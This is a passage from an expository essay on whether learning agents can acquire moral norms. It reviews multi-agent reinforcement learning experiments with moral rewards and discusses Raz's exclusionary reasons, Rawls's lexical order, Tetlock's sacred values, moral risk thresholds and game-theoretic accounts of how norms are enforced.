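All the formulas so far depend only on payoffs. Justice also concerns what people have done, and a reward can reflect this only if the agent has some record of the past. One simple version subtracts a penalty, ξ, when the agent defects on a player who cooperated in the previous round, on the principle that a cooperator is owed cooperation in return.

Suppose the designer subtracts this penalty from the ordinary payoff. Defecting brings 1 unit more than cooperating in either column of the table, so within a single round any penalty above 1 makes it better to cooperate with someone who has just cooperated. Defecting against someone who has just defected carries no penalty, so it remains the better choice.

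This covers only a small part of justice. The agent has no reason to compensate a player it has wronged, and the formula has no term for excuses or proportionate punishment. The penalty also works poorly when defections are accidental, because one random defection removes the other player's penalty for defecting in the next round, which then removes the first player's penalty in the round after that.

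### What agents learned from these rewards

Tennant and colleagues compared five moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma, their name for Chicken. They ran each pairing 100 times. These are the rewards and the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Agent | Reward in each round | With its own kind | With a selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus the other's | Both cooperate | Exploited in every run |
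| Deontological | −5 for defecting on a player who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Both cooperate | Exploited in every run |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Both cooperate | Exploited in every run |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum | Both defect in half of the runs | Both defect |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness | Both cooperate | Exploited in every run |

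In this design, the moral reward replaces the game's payoff instead of adding to it. The kindness agent gets a reward of 5 for cooperating, even when its partner defects and the game pays the partner 4 and the agent 1. It therefore has no incentive to defect, and its reward doesn't fall when it is exploited. The experiment shows how agents behave when they have only a moral concern, and Tennant and colleagues propose mixing selfish and moral rewards as a next step. Only the utilitarian agent's reward includes its own payoff, which makes it equivalent to an altruist with a = 1.

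Tennant and colleagues found that, against an opponent programmed always to defect, the deontological agent ended up defecting in about half of the runs. This happens because the moral reward replaces the game payoff. Against such an opponent the agent's reward is 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer either action. If it had also received the game payoff, it would have had a reason to defect.

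The mixed agent behaved like the kindness agent until the weight on equality passed 0.8, and then essentially like the equality agent. So at equal weights, the equality part made no visible difference.

The equality agent was also worse at producing equality than the others. At the end of 10,000 rounds it was still exploiting cooperative partners in 15 to 20% of the runs, and it stopped only when the researchers extended the training to 50,000 rounds. Even a reward that makes cooperation clearly the best choice can fail. When the agents tried random actions only 5% of the time, instead of exploring widely at first, pairs of utilitarian agents ended up in each of the four possible outcomes about equally often. They had fixed on early experience and never learned that cooperating brought a higher reward. A calculated threshold shows which behaviour has the highest reward, but the agent may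 not learn that behaviour in training.

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) added a maximin term to the task's ordinary rewards. Four agents gather berries to stay alive. In one version, each can harvest only its own plot, and some plots yield more than others. An agent can throw berries to its neighbours. It receives an extra 0.4 when its action improves the position of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't.

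When a neighbour is worst off and a thrown berry would help, the Rawlsian term makes throwing a berry more rewarding than eating one, at least in immediate reward. The comparison agents, which lack the term, get 0.5 for throwing and 1.0 for eating. The Rawlsian agents get 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating. (The researchers lowered the basic reward for eating from 1.0 to 0.8 so that the Rawlsian agents would not simply collect more reward.) Any term above 0.15 would have been enough to make throwing the better option.

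The Rawlsian groups shared more. Woodgate and colleagues measured well-being as how much longer an agent could survive on its health and stored berries. With the Rawlsian term, the worst-off agent's average well-being rose from 7.18 to 10.82, and inequality in well-being, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.20 to 0.10. However, the worst-off agent did not eat significantly more berries, and the groups survived only slightly longer, for 48.19 steps out of a possible 50 compared with 47.36.

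### Who does the work?

A group can be productive and still divide the work very unfairly. Hughes and colleagues used two simulated worlds, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that strips a patch loses it for good. Agents in both worlds can fine one another. Each fine takes 1 from the reward of the agent that imposes it and 50 from the target's.

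Guilt, a penalty for being ahead of others, and envy, a penalty for being behind, helped in different environments. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt penalty found solutions in which two of them cleaned regularly, while envy did not help. In Harvest, envy helped a great deal. One envious agent among five was enough, because it fined those who took more, but the group lost huge amounts of reward to the fines. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples, though they gained none themselves.

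Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, varied altruism and fairness separately. Their formula, for two agents with positive payoffs, is:

$$U = \left(w\, r_{\text{own}}^{\rho} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The weight $w$ (between 0 and 1) sets how much the agent's own payoff counts. The exponent $\rho$ (rho) controls fairness. At $\rho = 1$ the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values favour equal payoffs more strongly.

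In Cleanup, pairs of agents cleaned more as their altruism increased, but they divided the work very unequally when they gave their own payoff almost no weight. Lowering ρ barely changed the total amount of cleaning but spread it more evenly. In a harder version where cleaning often failed, both agents cleaned in nine of ten trials when they had both concerns. When each agent instead received the pair's average reward, one cleaned and the other ate in all ten. A sum or average of payoffs is the same whoever does the work, so that reward does not penalise this division.

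Agents in earlier work could read one another's rewards directly, which people cannot do. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn from its own experience how much reward an event such as eating an apple brings, then use this model to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do. They combined these estimates with a reward for benevolence, a reward for inequity aversion, and a reward that fixes a ratio between an agent's own outcome and the others'.

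Five selfish learners in Cleanup ate a total of 248 apples per episode. Benevolent agents that could read the others' true rewards ate 1,530, but the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that instead estimated those rewards, including future gains, ate 1,353, about 12% fewer than the benevolent group. Each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the poorest ate around 250.

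Inequity-averse agents that could see the true rewards did worse, collecting 964 apples. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the true rewards were misleading because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. With a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating. The estimate of future gains corrected this when agents could see the whole map, but destroyed cooperation when they could see only part of it.

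Another of their worlds, Escape Room, forces an unequal division within each episode. Three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. With every learner that solved it, the same agents pulled the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues then added a ledger that tracked how each agent had fared over many episodes and reduced the reward of agents that had been ahead. In one group of inequity-averse agents, the poorest agent went from losing 1 per episode to gaining 1.27. The agents shared the burden on average but had not learned to take turns. Too many or too few often pulled at once, which reduced the group's total from 17 to about 13.

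### What a weighted sum conceals

A weight means little without the scale of the term it multiplies. Suppose an agent receives its own payoff plus a weight times Tennant and colleagues' equality score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates with a cooperator if the weight exceeds 1.67. With Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the corresponding weight was 1/3. The first weight is five times as large because the equality score divides the payoff gap by the total payoff, which is 5 when one player exploits the other, not because the designer cares more about equality.

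Published weights are hard to compare for the same reason. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. That β has more effect than its size suggests, because their agents compare running totals that fade over time, so the same apple counts at many successive steps. If 95% of the total carried over from each step to the next, one apple would count 20 times over in the long run. Mohamed and colleagues, whose agents sometimes use rescaled scores, warn that a larger weight in one of their methods "is not a stronger preference in the other". In Cleanup with three agents, they used a benevolence weight of 0.01 for one method and 2 for another.

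Adding up payoffs also assumes that a unit is worth the same to everybody. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by having two of five agents value an apple at 2 instead of 1. The agents still valued the others' apples as they valued their own, and they continued to cooperate. But no group, including those that could see the true rewards, took the difference into account when dividing the apples.

Some outcomes are never the single best choice, whatever the weights. Take the two workers with 12 units to divide, and suppose the one who did two thirds of the work decides the split and learns from both altruism and inequity aversion. While this worker is ahead, each further unit they keep changes their reward by 1 − a − 2β. This change is the same at 7 units as at 11, so they do best either by keeping all 12 or by splitting equally. While they are behind, each further unit changes their reward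 by 1 − a + 2α, so they do best either by moving up to an equal split or by giving everything away. Apart from ties, the best amount to keep is therefore 12, 6 or 0. The split by desert, 8 and 4, can be a best choice only when 1 − a − 2β is exactly zero, and then every split from 6/6 to 12/0 is equally good.

Wei and colleagues' curved formula can produce the split. As ρ approaches 0, an agent with w = 2/3 prefers to keep two thirds of the total, which is 8, but it would prefer the same if it had done only a third of the work. The formula contains no information about who did what, and adjusting the weights cannot supply it. A designer could add a penalty for departing from each worker's share of the labour, but would then have decided in advance that people should be paid according to their labour. The same problem arises if one worker lied about the hours, because none of the formulas for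 altruism or inequality can represent a lie.

It also matters who chose the weights and why. Hughes and colleagues tried many values and kept those that gave the strongest results. Wei and colleagues also searched for theirs, and settled on ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup but 0.6 in Harvest. If ρ expressed how much fairness matters, it would be odd for its value to differ between two apple-gathering games. These weights look more like settings tuned for performance.

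Even deciding which settings work well requires a choice of values. Mohamed and colleagues selected settings first by total harvest and then by Nash welfare, a measure that, for a given total, is highest when everyone gets the same. In Cleanup with five agents, selecting by total harvest gave a group that ate 1,405 apples, of which the poorest member got about 5. Selecting by Nash welfare gave a group that ate 1,353, of which the poorest got about 250. The researchers, not the agents, chose between these criteria. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that putting different objectives on one numerical scale allows implicit comparisons between outcomes.

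### Has anything emerged?

One objection is that altruistic behaviour is unsurprising when the designer has written altruism into the reward. This is clearly right about the kindness agent, which is rewarded for cooperating and learns to cooperate. It also applies to altruists with a > 1/2 in our Prisoner's Dilemma, because the designer could have predicted their behaviour with two lines of arithmetic. Such agents don't need a norm, either. Each does best by cooperating whatever the others do, so the group doesn't need expectations or sanctions to sustain cooperation.

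When a reward function leaves more than one equilibrium, however, it does not by itself determine how the agents will behave. Two equality agents end up defecting in some runs and not in others, although their reward function is the same in all of them. The difference comes from the history of their interaction, which the designer did not write. A moderate concern for fairness therefore leaves more room for a norm to emerge than strong altruism does, because it makes cooperation worthwhile only among agents that can count on one another.

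The larger worlds also produced patterns that nobody specified. Two of Hughes and colleagues' five agents took up cleaning, and Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents split into eaters and uncompensated cleaners. That split emerged from a concern for others' welfare, yet many people would consider it unjust. So a group can develop arrangements that its designer neither specified nor wanted, but this does not make them moral norms.

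Woodgate and colleagues report that norms emerged, such as healthy agents throwing berries to neighbours who are doing badly. They count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents adopt it, which means all of them in a group of four. But all four have the same Rawlsian term in their rewards, and the sanction comes from each agent's own program rather than from its neighbours. Like the animals at the shared water source, each agent might be responding separately to the same conditions. To show that the group maintains the pattern, one would want to see the other agents react when one stops sharing.

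The fines in Harvest come closer. One agent's sanctions keep the others from overharvesting, so the pattern of conduct depends on a reaction to violations. But the agent that imposes the fines loses reward when it falls behind the others, not when it sees a patch destroyed, so it would have the same reason to fine an agent that was merely lucky. The designer supplied the envy and the policing emerged from it, but the agent need not have learned a rule against overharvesting.

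But this objection can be taken too far, because people also get much of their concern for others from evolution and upbringing. Kitcher's history of ethics begins with animals that already have some altruism. If any built-in concern for others ruled out emergent moral norms, humans would have none. It is more useful to compare what the reward already contains with what the group adds. In these experiments the reward contains the concern for others, while the group adds a division of labour, a choice between equilibria and, in Harvest, some enforcement. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether the concern itself could emerge, for instance if learning agents evolved an aversion to inequality over many generations.

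## Can a value that is traded off still be a moral norm?

A weighted reward lets an agent trade any moral concern in it for enough of something else. If an agent loses 5 points for breaking a promise, it does best to break one whenever that gains it more than 5. People who believe in keeping promises don't usually think this way. They would say that a promise rules out certain things, such as dropping a friend because something more amusing has come up. If moral norms work by keeping people from weighing certain considerations at all, an agent that learns from a weighted sum may be unable to have one, however large the weight.

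Hodgson (2013), in *The Evolution of Morality and the End of Economic Man*, raises a similar objection to economists who explain human cooperation by "social preferences". A person with such preferences cares about others but still maximises their own utility. Hodgson argues that morality means doing the right thing whether or not one likes it. Most of us would not murder even in a country that did not punish it, because we believe murder is wrong.

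An economist might answer that this belief is just a very strong preference. Hodgson replies that some utility function can be fitted to the behaviour of anything, so the fit explains nothing. This is a fair objection when applied to people, because economists infer their utility functions from past behaviour. It is weaker for artificial learners, because the designer writes the reward first and the reward helps to cause the behaviour. Hodgson also cites the economist Viktor Vanberg's distinction between preferring certain outcomes and preferring to act by a rule. But a reward can depend on acts as well as outcomes. Tennant and colleagues' deontological agent, for example, lost 5 for defecting on a cooperator, whatever the outcome. Part of the objection remains, because the agent would still break this rule for a gain of more than 5.

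### What a promise excludes

The philosopher Joseph Raz explained what it means for a norm to exclude something from being weighed. Heuer (2023) illustrates the idea in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* with a promise to meet a friend for lunch. The promise gives me a reason to go and also an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, I should not stay away because I am a bit tired or because my neighbour is giving a nice brunch. Raz calls the combination of a reason to act and an exclusionary reason a *protected reason*.

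The promise need not be important, since even trivial promises bind the people who make them. An elderly relative's urgent need for help can still override it, because the promise never excluded reasons of that kind.

To see how this differs from weighing, suppose the promise counts for 3, the brunch for 4 and the relative's need for 10. An agent that weighs them would break the promise to go to the brunch. A designer could raise the promise's weight to 5, but a brunch worth 50 would still outweigh it, and a weight above 50 would make the agent abandon the relative. No fixed weight makes the agent refuse every brunch and still help the relative, whereas an agent with the exclusion does both.

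A designer could get the same behaviour from a conditional reward that gives no credit for pleasures the agent obtains by breaking a promise. The agent would still be maximising a number. So the objection applies only to rewards in which anything can compensate for anything else, as in a plain weighted sum.

The condition would have to be narrow, because on Raz's account the excluded reasons keep their force. Heuer describes a parent who promises to choose a school on the child's interests alone. The fees and commute of a distant, expensive school are still real burdens, and the parent is lucky if the best school turns out to be cheap and nearby. Heuer adds that a promise excludes such reasons only as grounds for breaking it, so someone who keeps a lunch promise because lunch will be fun has done nothing wrong.

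Exclusion also has a theoretical drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* suggests that defenders of strict duties seem to need something like Raz's idea, since otherwise a modest duty could lose to the good of preventing many future violations. But it says the idea needs considerable defence. Part of what needs defending is the list of what each norm excludes, which is assumed without argument in the numbers above.

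### Ranking one principle first

A stricter way to protect a value is to put it first in a fixed order. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls this a *lexical order*, after the way a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. In such an order, the second principle applies only once the first is satisfied. Rawls ranks equal liberty above the principle that governs economic inequality, so a society may not give up equal liberty to become richer.

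Rawls notes that, in general, no continuous utility function can represent such an order. For example, if a weighted sum counts a unit of liberty as 1,000 and a unit of wealth as 1, then 1,001 units of wealth outweigh one unit of liberty. Giving liberty a larger weight only raises the amount of wealth needed to outweigh it.

Rawls has doubts about lexical orders too. They seem to offend "our sense of moderation", and they work only if people can fully satisfy the first principle. If the first principle required people to produce as much welfare as possible, the later principles would never matter. He concludes that a lexical order "cannot be strictly correct" in general but may be a useful approximation.

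Rawls does not treat balancing as a failure to be moral either. On the view he calls intuitionism, people have several basic principles, such as total welfare and equality, and can only judge case by case how much of one makes up for a loss of another. Rawls grants that this may be true, but he objects that if two people balance the principles differently and neither can give a reason for their weights, they have nothing left to discuss. He therefore calls intuitionism "half a conception" of justice. The same objection applies to the weights that researchers tuned for performance in Cleanup and Harvest. But the fault there is in how they set the weights, not in using weights, since someone could have a good reason for the weights they choose.

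### Money against a life, and a life against a life

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a *sacred value* as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is an offence. They asked students from political groups to judge ordinary purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and sales of things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the other sales. Libertarians were scarcely annoyed by either.

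In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who could pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on other hospital needs. In another version, Robert had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick boy of six. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought. The table gives the average outrage at his decision:

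| Choice | Robert's decision | Quick | After long thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the money | Saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or the money | Keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another child | Saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another child | Saves the other child | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of Robert for agonising when he had to choose between two children, but worse of him for agonising when the choice was between a child's life and money, even if he then saved Johnny. So they objected to weighing a life against money, not to weighing as such. Similarly, a promise excludes the brunch from consideration but not the relative.

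This is evidence about what people say they condemn, and Tetlock and colleagues point out that people's actual choices may differ. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often accept such a trade-off once somebody redescribes it as a routine choice or as a tragic one between two sacred values. Somebody could easily redescribe Robert's choice this way, since better equipment might save other patients. The line between permitted and forbidden comparisons affects how people react, but a skilful speaker can move it.

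The reactions also depended on knowing how Robert decided. Learners that see only each other's last move in a Prisoner's Dilemma could not enforce a norm like this, because to them an agent that cooperates at once looks the same as one that nearly defected. Language models that explain their decisions to one another might be able to enforce it.

### Do people balance moral values coherently?

If moral values could not be traded against each other, we would expect people faced with two of them to stick to one or swing between them. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested this with a dilemma about war. Country A is certain to defeat country B, but bombing civilians would make B surrender sooner, so fewer soldiers would die. The 1,745 American participants said what they felt was morally right in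 21 scenarios, in which between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Most scenarios offered intermediate options as well as the two extremes.

Everyone answered the 21 scenarios twice. In one version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

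Seventy-one percent of participants gave at least one compromise answer, in which some civilians die to save some of the soldiers. The researchers then checked whether each person's answers were consistent with a single ranking of outcomes, a standard that economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference. For example, the extreme options in one scenario are to spare 3 million civilians or save 6 million soldiers. In another, they are to spare 2 million civilians or save 7 million soldiers. Someone who chooses to save the soldiers in the first scenario and spare the civilians in the second is inconsistent, because the second time they give up more soldiers to spare fewer civilians.

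A participant could commit up to 152 such violations, and simulated participants who answered at random typically committed 61. Among the people who compromised, 58% to 64% committed none, depending on the version, and about 90% committed seven or fewer. Their answers also changed sensibly between versions. In a formula fitted to the average answers, where 0.5 means civilians and soldiers count equally, the weight on civilians was 0.61 in the basic version, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

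Consistency alone does not show that someone is weighing civilian lives against soldiers' lives. A participant who never sacrifices a civilian is consistent, and 367 participants gave the same extreme answer throughout. Guzmán and colleagues' claim that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises also seems too strong. Apart from rounding, someone who always spared half of the civilians would be consistent, because sparing half is always best for a person who ranks outcomes by multiplying civilians spared by soldiers saved. As a group, though, the participants did not simply follow this rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

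The psychologists Joshua Greene and Fiery Cushman had earlier proposed that the thought of killing an innocent person triggers an alarm-like response that can't be traded off against other considerations. Greene responded to the study by saying that this theory allows that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that no version of the theory explains why the compromises are so consistent. Whichever side is right about the mechanism, the finding is evidence against the idea that a moral value can never be traded off. It doesn't conflict with Tetlock's results, because the war dilemma asked participants to weigh lives against other lives, not against money.

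### When a penalty looks like a rule

Some philosophers who believe in strict duties also allow people to break them when enough is at stake. In *Deontology*, Rawling describes a *threshold constraint*, which forbids a kind of act only up to a certain point. It might forbid killing one person to save five, but not to save a million. An agent that loses 1,000 units of reward for killing and gains 1 for each life saved would behave the same way, with a threshold of 1,000 lives. It would be odd to say that someone who would kill only to save a city has no norm against killing. So a finite penalty doesn't by itself show that an agent lacks a moral norm either.

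A large enough penalty can hide the fact that an agent is trading off a value. Let *g* be what the agent gains from a violation and *P* the penalty in its reward. An act that is certain to violate the norm changes its reward by *g* − *P*. If no gain exceeds some maximum *M*, and *P* is greater than *M*, this is always a loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting never gains a player more than 1 in a round. An agent with a penalty of 100 for defecting would therefore always do better to cooperate, and to an observer it would seem to follow an absolute rule.

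Risk separates the two. Suppose an action brings the gain for certain but leads to a violation only with probability *p*. The agent expects to benefit if

$$g - pP > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{g}{P}$$

An agent that trades off a gain of 1 against a penalty of 100 accepts any chance of a violation below 1%. At 0.5%, it gains 1 and expects to lose 0.5. An agent that treats the rule as absolute and also applies it to risks refuses the gamble. If the agent that trades off takes 200 such independent gambles, it has a 63% chance of committing at least one violation, although it would never commit one outright for the same gain. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.01%, but the agent still accepts risks below that.

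The result for certain violations also holds only if there is a real ceiling on gains. A game has one, but outside a game, benefits to many people can add up without limit. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses a way to impose a ceiling. If one headache counts as −1, two as −1½, three as −1¾ and so on, no number of headaches reaches −2, and a death that counts as −2 is worse than all of them. But the eleventh person's headache then matters less than a thousandth as much as the first person's, which is hard to justify to the eleventh person.

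Even if the reward attaches a penalty to breaking a rule, the agent may not weigh that penalty when it decides. Tennant and colleagues' experiments showed that a trained agent may not do what its reward favours. If training included only certain violations, the agent has learned nothing about small risks of violation, and might ignore them or avoid them as though they were certain. It might also have learned a habit of never violating the rule, and compare nothing when it acts.

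### The trouble with tolerating no risk

It can be unclear what an absolute rule requires when outcomes are uncertain, even if the rule looks more moral than a value that is traded off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes that principles made for outcomes that are certain are often hard to extend to risky ones. For example, the rule that killing an innocent person is always wrong leaves open whether it is wrong to take an action with a tiny chance of killing one.

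Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways an absolute rule could treat the risk of violating it, and finds a problem with each. If the rule forbids any risk of violation, it forbids nearly everything. Even an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid nearly every action, since any action might break a forgotten promise. If the rule applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies. If it applies above some probability, such as 1%, it can permit two actions separately but not together, since two independent actions that each carry a 0.9% risk have a joint risk of about 1.8%. Criminal courts face the same problem, because a court that requires certainty will convict nobody, while one that accepts less will punish some innocent people.

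An infinite penalty does not help, because any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, however small the chance. Smith imagines a doctor with three medicines that would each cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million chance of killing the patient. With an infinite penalty for death, all three come out equally bad, although the third is obviously the right choice. Smith's remedy is to score deaths and lesser harms separately, compare deaths first, and ignore risks that are small enough. Smith would judge "small enough" by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by its probability alone. This keeps the lexical order, in which deaths are ranked ahead of lesser harms, but it permits some risks of death.

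People already hold moral norms that allow small risks. Driving to the shops carries a small chance of killing somebody, but people don't conclude that drivers lack a norm against killing. The same people condemn drunk driving, even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. A norm against killing seems to come with further norms about how much risk a person may impose and for what reasons. An agent that accepts small risks could therefore still have a moral norm. This would be harder to say of an agent that repeatedly sought out risks just under its limit for trivial gains.

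### What may buy a violation

Whether a value can be outweighed matters less than what can outweigh it. Two agents might both break a promise when a competing consideration reaches a weight of 6. The first would do so as readily for a brunch as for a relative in need, if each had that weight. The second would do so only for the relative. The first agent treats its promise as one good among others, and calling that a moral norm would stretch the term. The second can weigh, compromise and give way, and still have a norm, because its own convenience never counts as a reason to break its word.

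A harder case is an agent whose penalty for breaking a promise exceeds any possible private gain. If a moral norm is whatever sustains cooperation, the high penalty may be enough. On Southwood's account it is not, because the agent would have to keep the promise for the right kind of reason, and a large numerical penalty is not a reason.

A group can exclude some reasons for an action even if none of its agents does so individually. Suppose foraging agents punish a member for taking a neighbour's berries to eat more, but not for taking them to feed a starving third agent. Each agent might still weigh everything on a single scale, including the punishment it expects. But the group's reactions would depend on the reason for taking the berries, and no single weight on theft could make that distinction. If the agents instead let anyone who paid a fine take berries, and then treated the matter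 as closed, the fine would work as a fee, and they would have a market in berries rather than a norm against taking them.

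## How can agents that pursue only reward come to follow and enforce norms?

An agent whose reward is only its own payoff in a game will learn to follow a rule only where doing so increases that payoff, and the same is true of punishing rule-breakers. Agents can learn to do both even if they have no idea that there is a rule. This requires fairly specific conditions, but a surprisingly wide range of rules can emerge under them.

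### Playing the same game again

In one round of our Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always gets 1 more by defecting. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a defection in one round can also change what the other player does in later rounds. Suppose both players cooperate until either one defects, and then both defect in every later round.

How much tomorrow matters depends on the *discount factor*, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. A unit of reward one round from now counts as δ units today, a unit two rounds from now as δ², and so on. (δ can also stand for the probability that there will be another round.) Continued cooperation is then worth

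$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A player who defects gets 4 now and 2 in every later round:

$$4 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2. A defector gains 1 unit at once and loses 1 unit in every later round. The later losses add up to 1 at δ = 1/2 and to 9 at δ = 0.9.

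The threat is also believable, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. A player can follow the same policy by remembering only the previous round and cooperating only if both players cooperated in it. The learners in Tennant and colleagues' experiments could see the previous round.

The calculation shows that cooperation can last once two players have reached it, but not that they will reach it. When both players already defect, an agent that tries cooperating for one round lowers its own payoff, which may be why learners trained only on the game's payoff so often end up defecting. Permanent retaliation is fragile, since a single accidental defection ends cooperation for ever. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, cooperates again once the other player does. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, credits the political scientist Robert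 Axelrod with popularising it as another equilibrium of the repeated game. With our payoffs, it also needs a δ of at least 1/2.

### Too many equilibria

Retaliation can support much more than steady cooperation. Two players could follow any of these patterns and treat every departure from it as a reason to defect for good:

| Pattern | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
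| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The second defects every third round, the first never does | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| Both always defect | 2 | 2 |

All four are equilibria once δ reaches about 0.83. In the third pattern, one player regularly exploits the other, who puts up with it because protesting would bring only 2 a round. By what game theorists call the folk theorem, any outcome that both players prefer to the breakdown of cooperation can be an equilibrium if they care enough about the future. Binmore concludes that the problem for evolution was "an embarrassingly large number" of cooperative arrangements, not a lack of them.

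In Binmore's view, fairness norms evolved to choose among these arrangements. When polite guests share a dish that is in short supply, they seldom discuss who gets what, and yet the dish gets divided. The rule they use, according to Binmore, is roughly one that psychologists have found in experiments, which makes each person's gain proportional to their worth:

$$\frac{g_A}{w_A} = \frac{g_B}{w_B}$$

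Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are what two people gain by cooperating, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights the group gives them. If our two workers count equally, they get 6 units each. If their weights depend on labour, they get 8 and 4. The formula takes the weights as given, and Binmore holds that culture sets them. At an eighteenth-century table, for example, a poor relative who took a generous helping would soon have learned that poor relatives were due a smaller share.

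Binmore assumes that people will cheat whenever they can, so a fairness norm must be self-policing, like the arrangement it selects. That suits reward-driven agents. But Binmore also expects culture to adjust people's worth until the fair division matches the one that self-interested bargainers would reach. In the long run, what a group calls fair would follow its members' bargaining power. Binmore also believes that humans are biologically hardwired with the procedure for finding the fair division, which a learner that starts with an empty table of estimates lacks.

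The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) how equal division could spread without one. In the game of divide-the-cake, two players each claim a share. If the claims fit within the cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. With 12 units and three possible claims, a player's payoffs are:

| Own claim | Other claims 4 | Other claims 6 | Other claims 8 |
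|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **6** | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **8** | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Players meet at random, and claims that earn more become more common. If everybody claims 6, the population is stable, because a lone player who claimed 4 would get only 4 and one who claimed 8 would get nothing. A population in which half claim 4 and half claim 8 is also stable. Those who claim 4 always get it and those who claim 8 get it half the time, so both average 4, while a newcomer who claimed 6 would average only 3. In this population, players with different claims divide the cake unequally, and a third of the cake is wasted on average.

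Skyrms drew attention to the effect of players meeting their own kind more often than they would by chance. Suppose each player meets its own kind with probability *e* and a random member of the population otherwise. In the mixed population, a few newcomers who claim 6 average 3 + 6*e*, while the others still average 4. Fair claims spread once *e* exceeds 1/6, so a weak tendency to meet one's own kind is enough to break up the unequal arrangement. But if greedy players managed to seek out modest ones, the inequality would become more secure.

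Equal division does well here partly because nothing distinguishes the players. If half of them wore red and half wore blue, "reds claim 8 and blues claim 4" would be an equilibrium whenever a red met a blue, since neither could gain by changing its claim alone. The agents also did no work for the cake. Equal division is the natural way for them to coordinate, but coordinating this way is different from caring about what each is due.

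### Who pays to punish?

In a large group, retaliating by defecting harms cooperators as well as defectors. Penalising only the defector avoids this. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, the theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built two models of such punishment. There was an equilibrium with a good deal of cooperation when punishers punished only free riders, but any behaviour could be stable when they also punished cooperators who failed to punish.

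Suppose 20 agents have a rule that everybody must throw away one berry each morning. Anyone who keeps the berry must give one berry to each of the other 19 as a fine, and anyone who sees a violation and doesn't demand the fine owes the same. An agent that keeps its berry therefore gains one and loses 19. While everyone else enforces the rule, no agent can do better by breaking it or by ignoring a violation. A newcomer would therefore have good reason to obey the rule, even though it helps nobody.

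This makes sanctions poor evidence that a norm does any good. To explain why human norms so often favour cooperation, some anthropologists add that groups settle into all sorts of norms, and the groups with cooperative ones outcompete the rest. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that people punish violators of whatever norm they find. Smith reads the evidence as showing that people evaluate and reshape their norms instead. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* likewise questions whether real people punish those who merely fail to punish. If they don't, the "anything" result is less relevant to human history, though a designer could still build agents that punish in this way.

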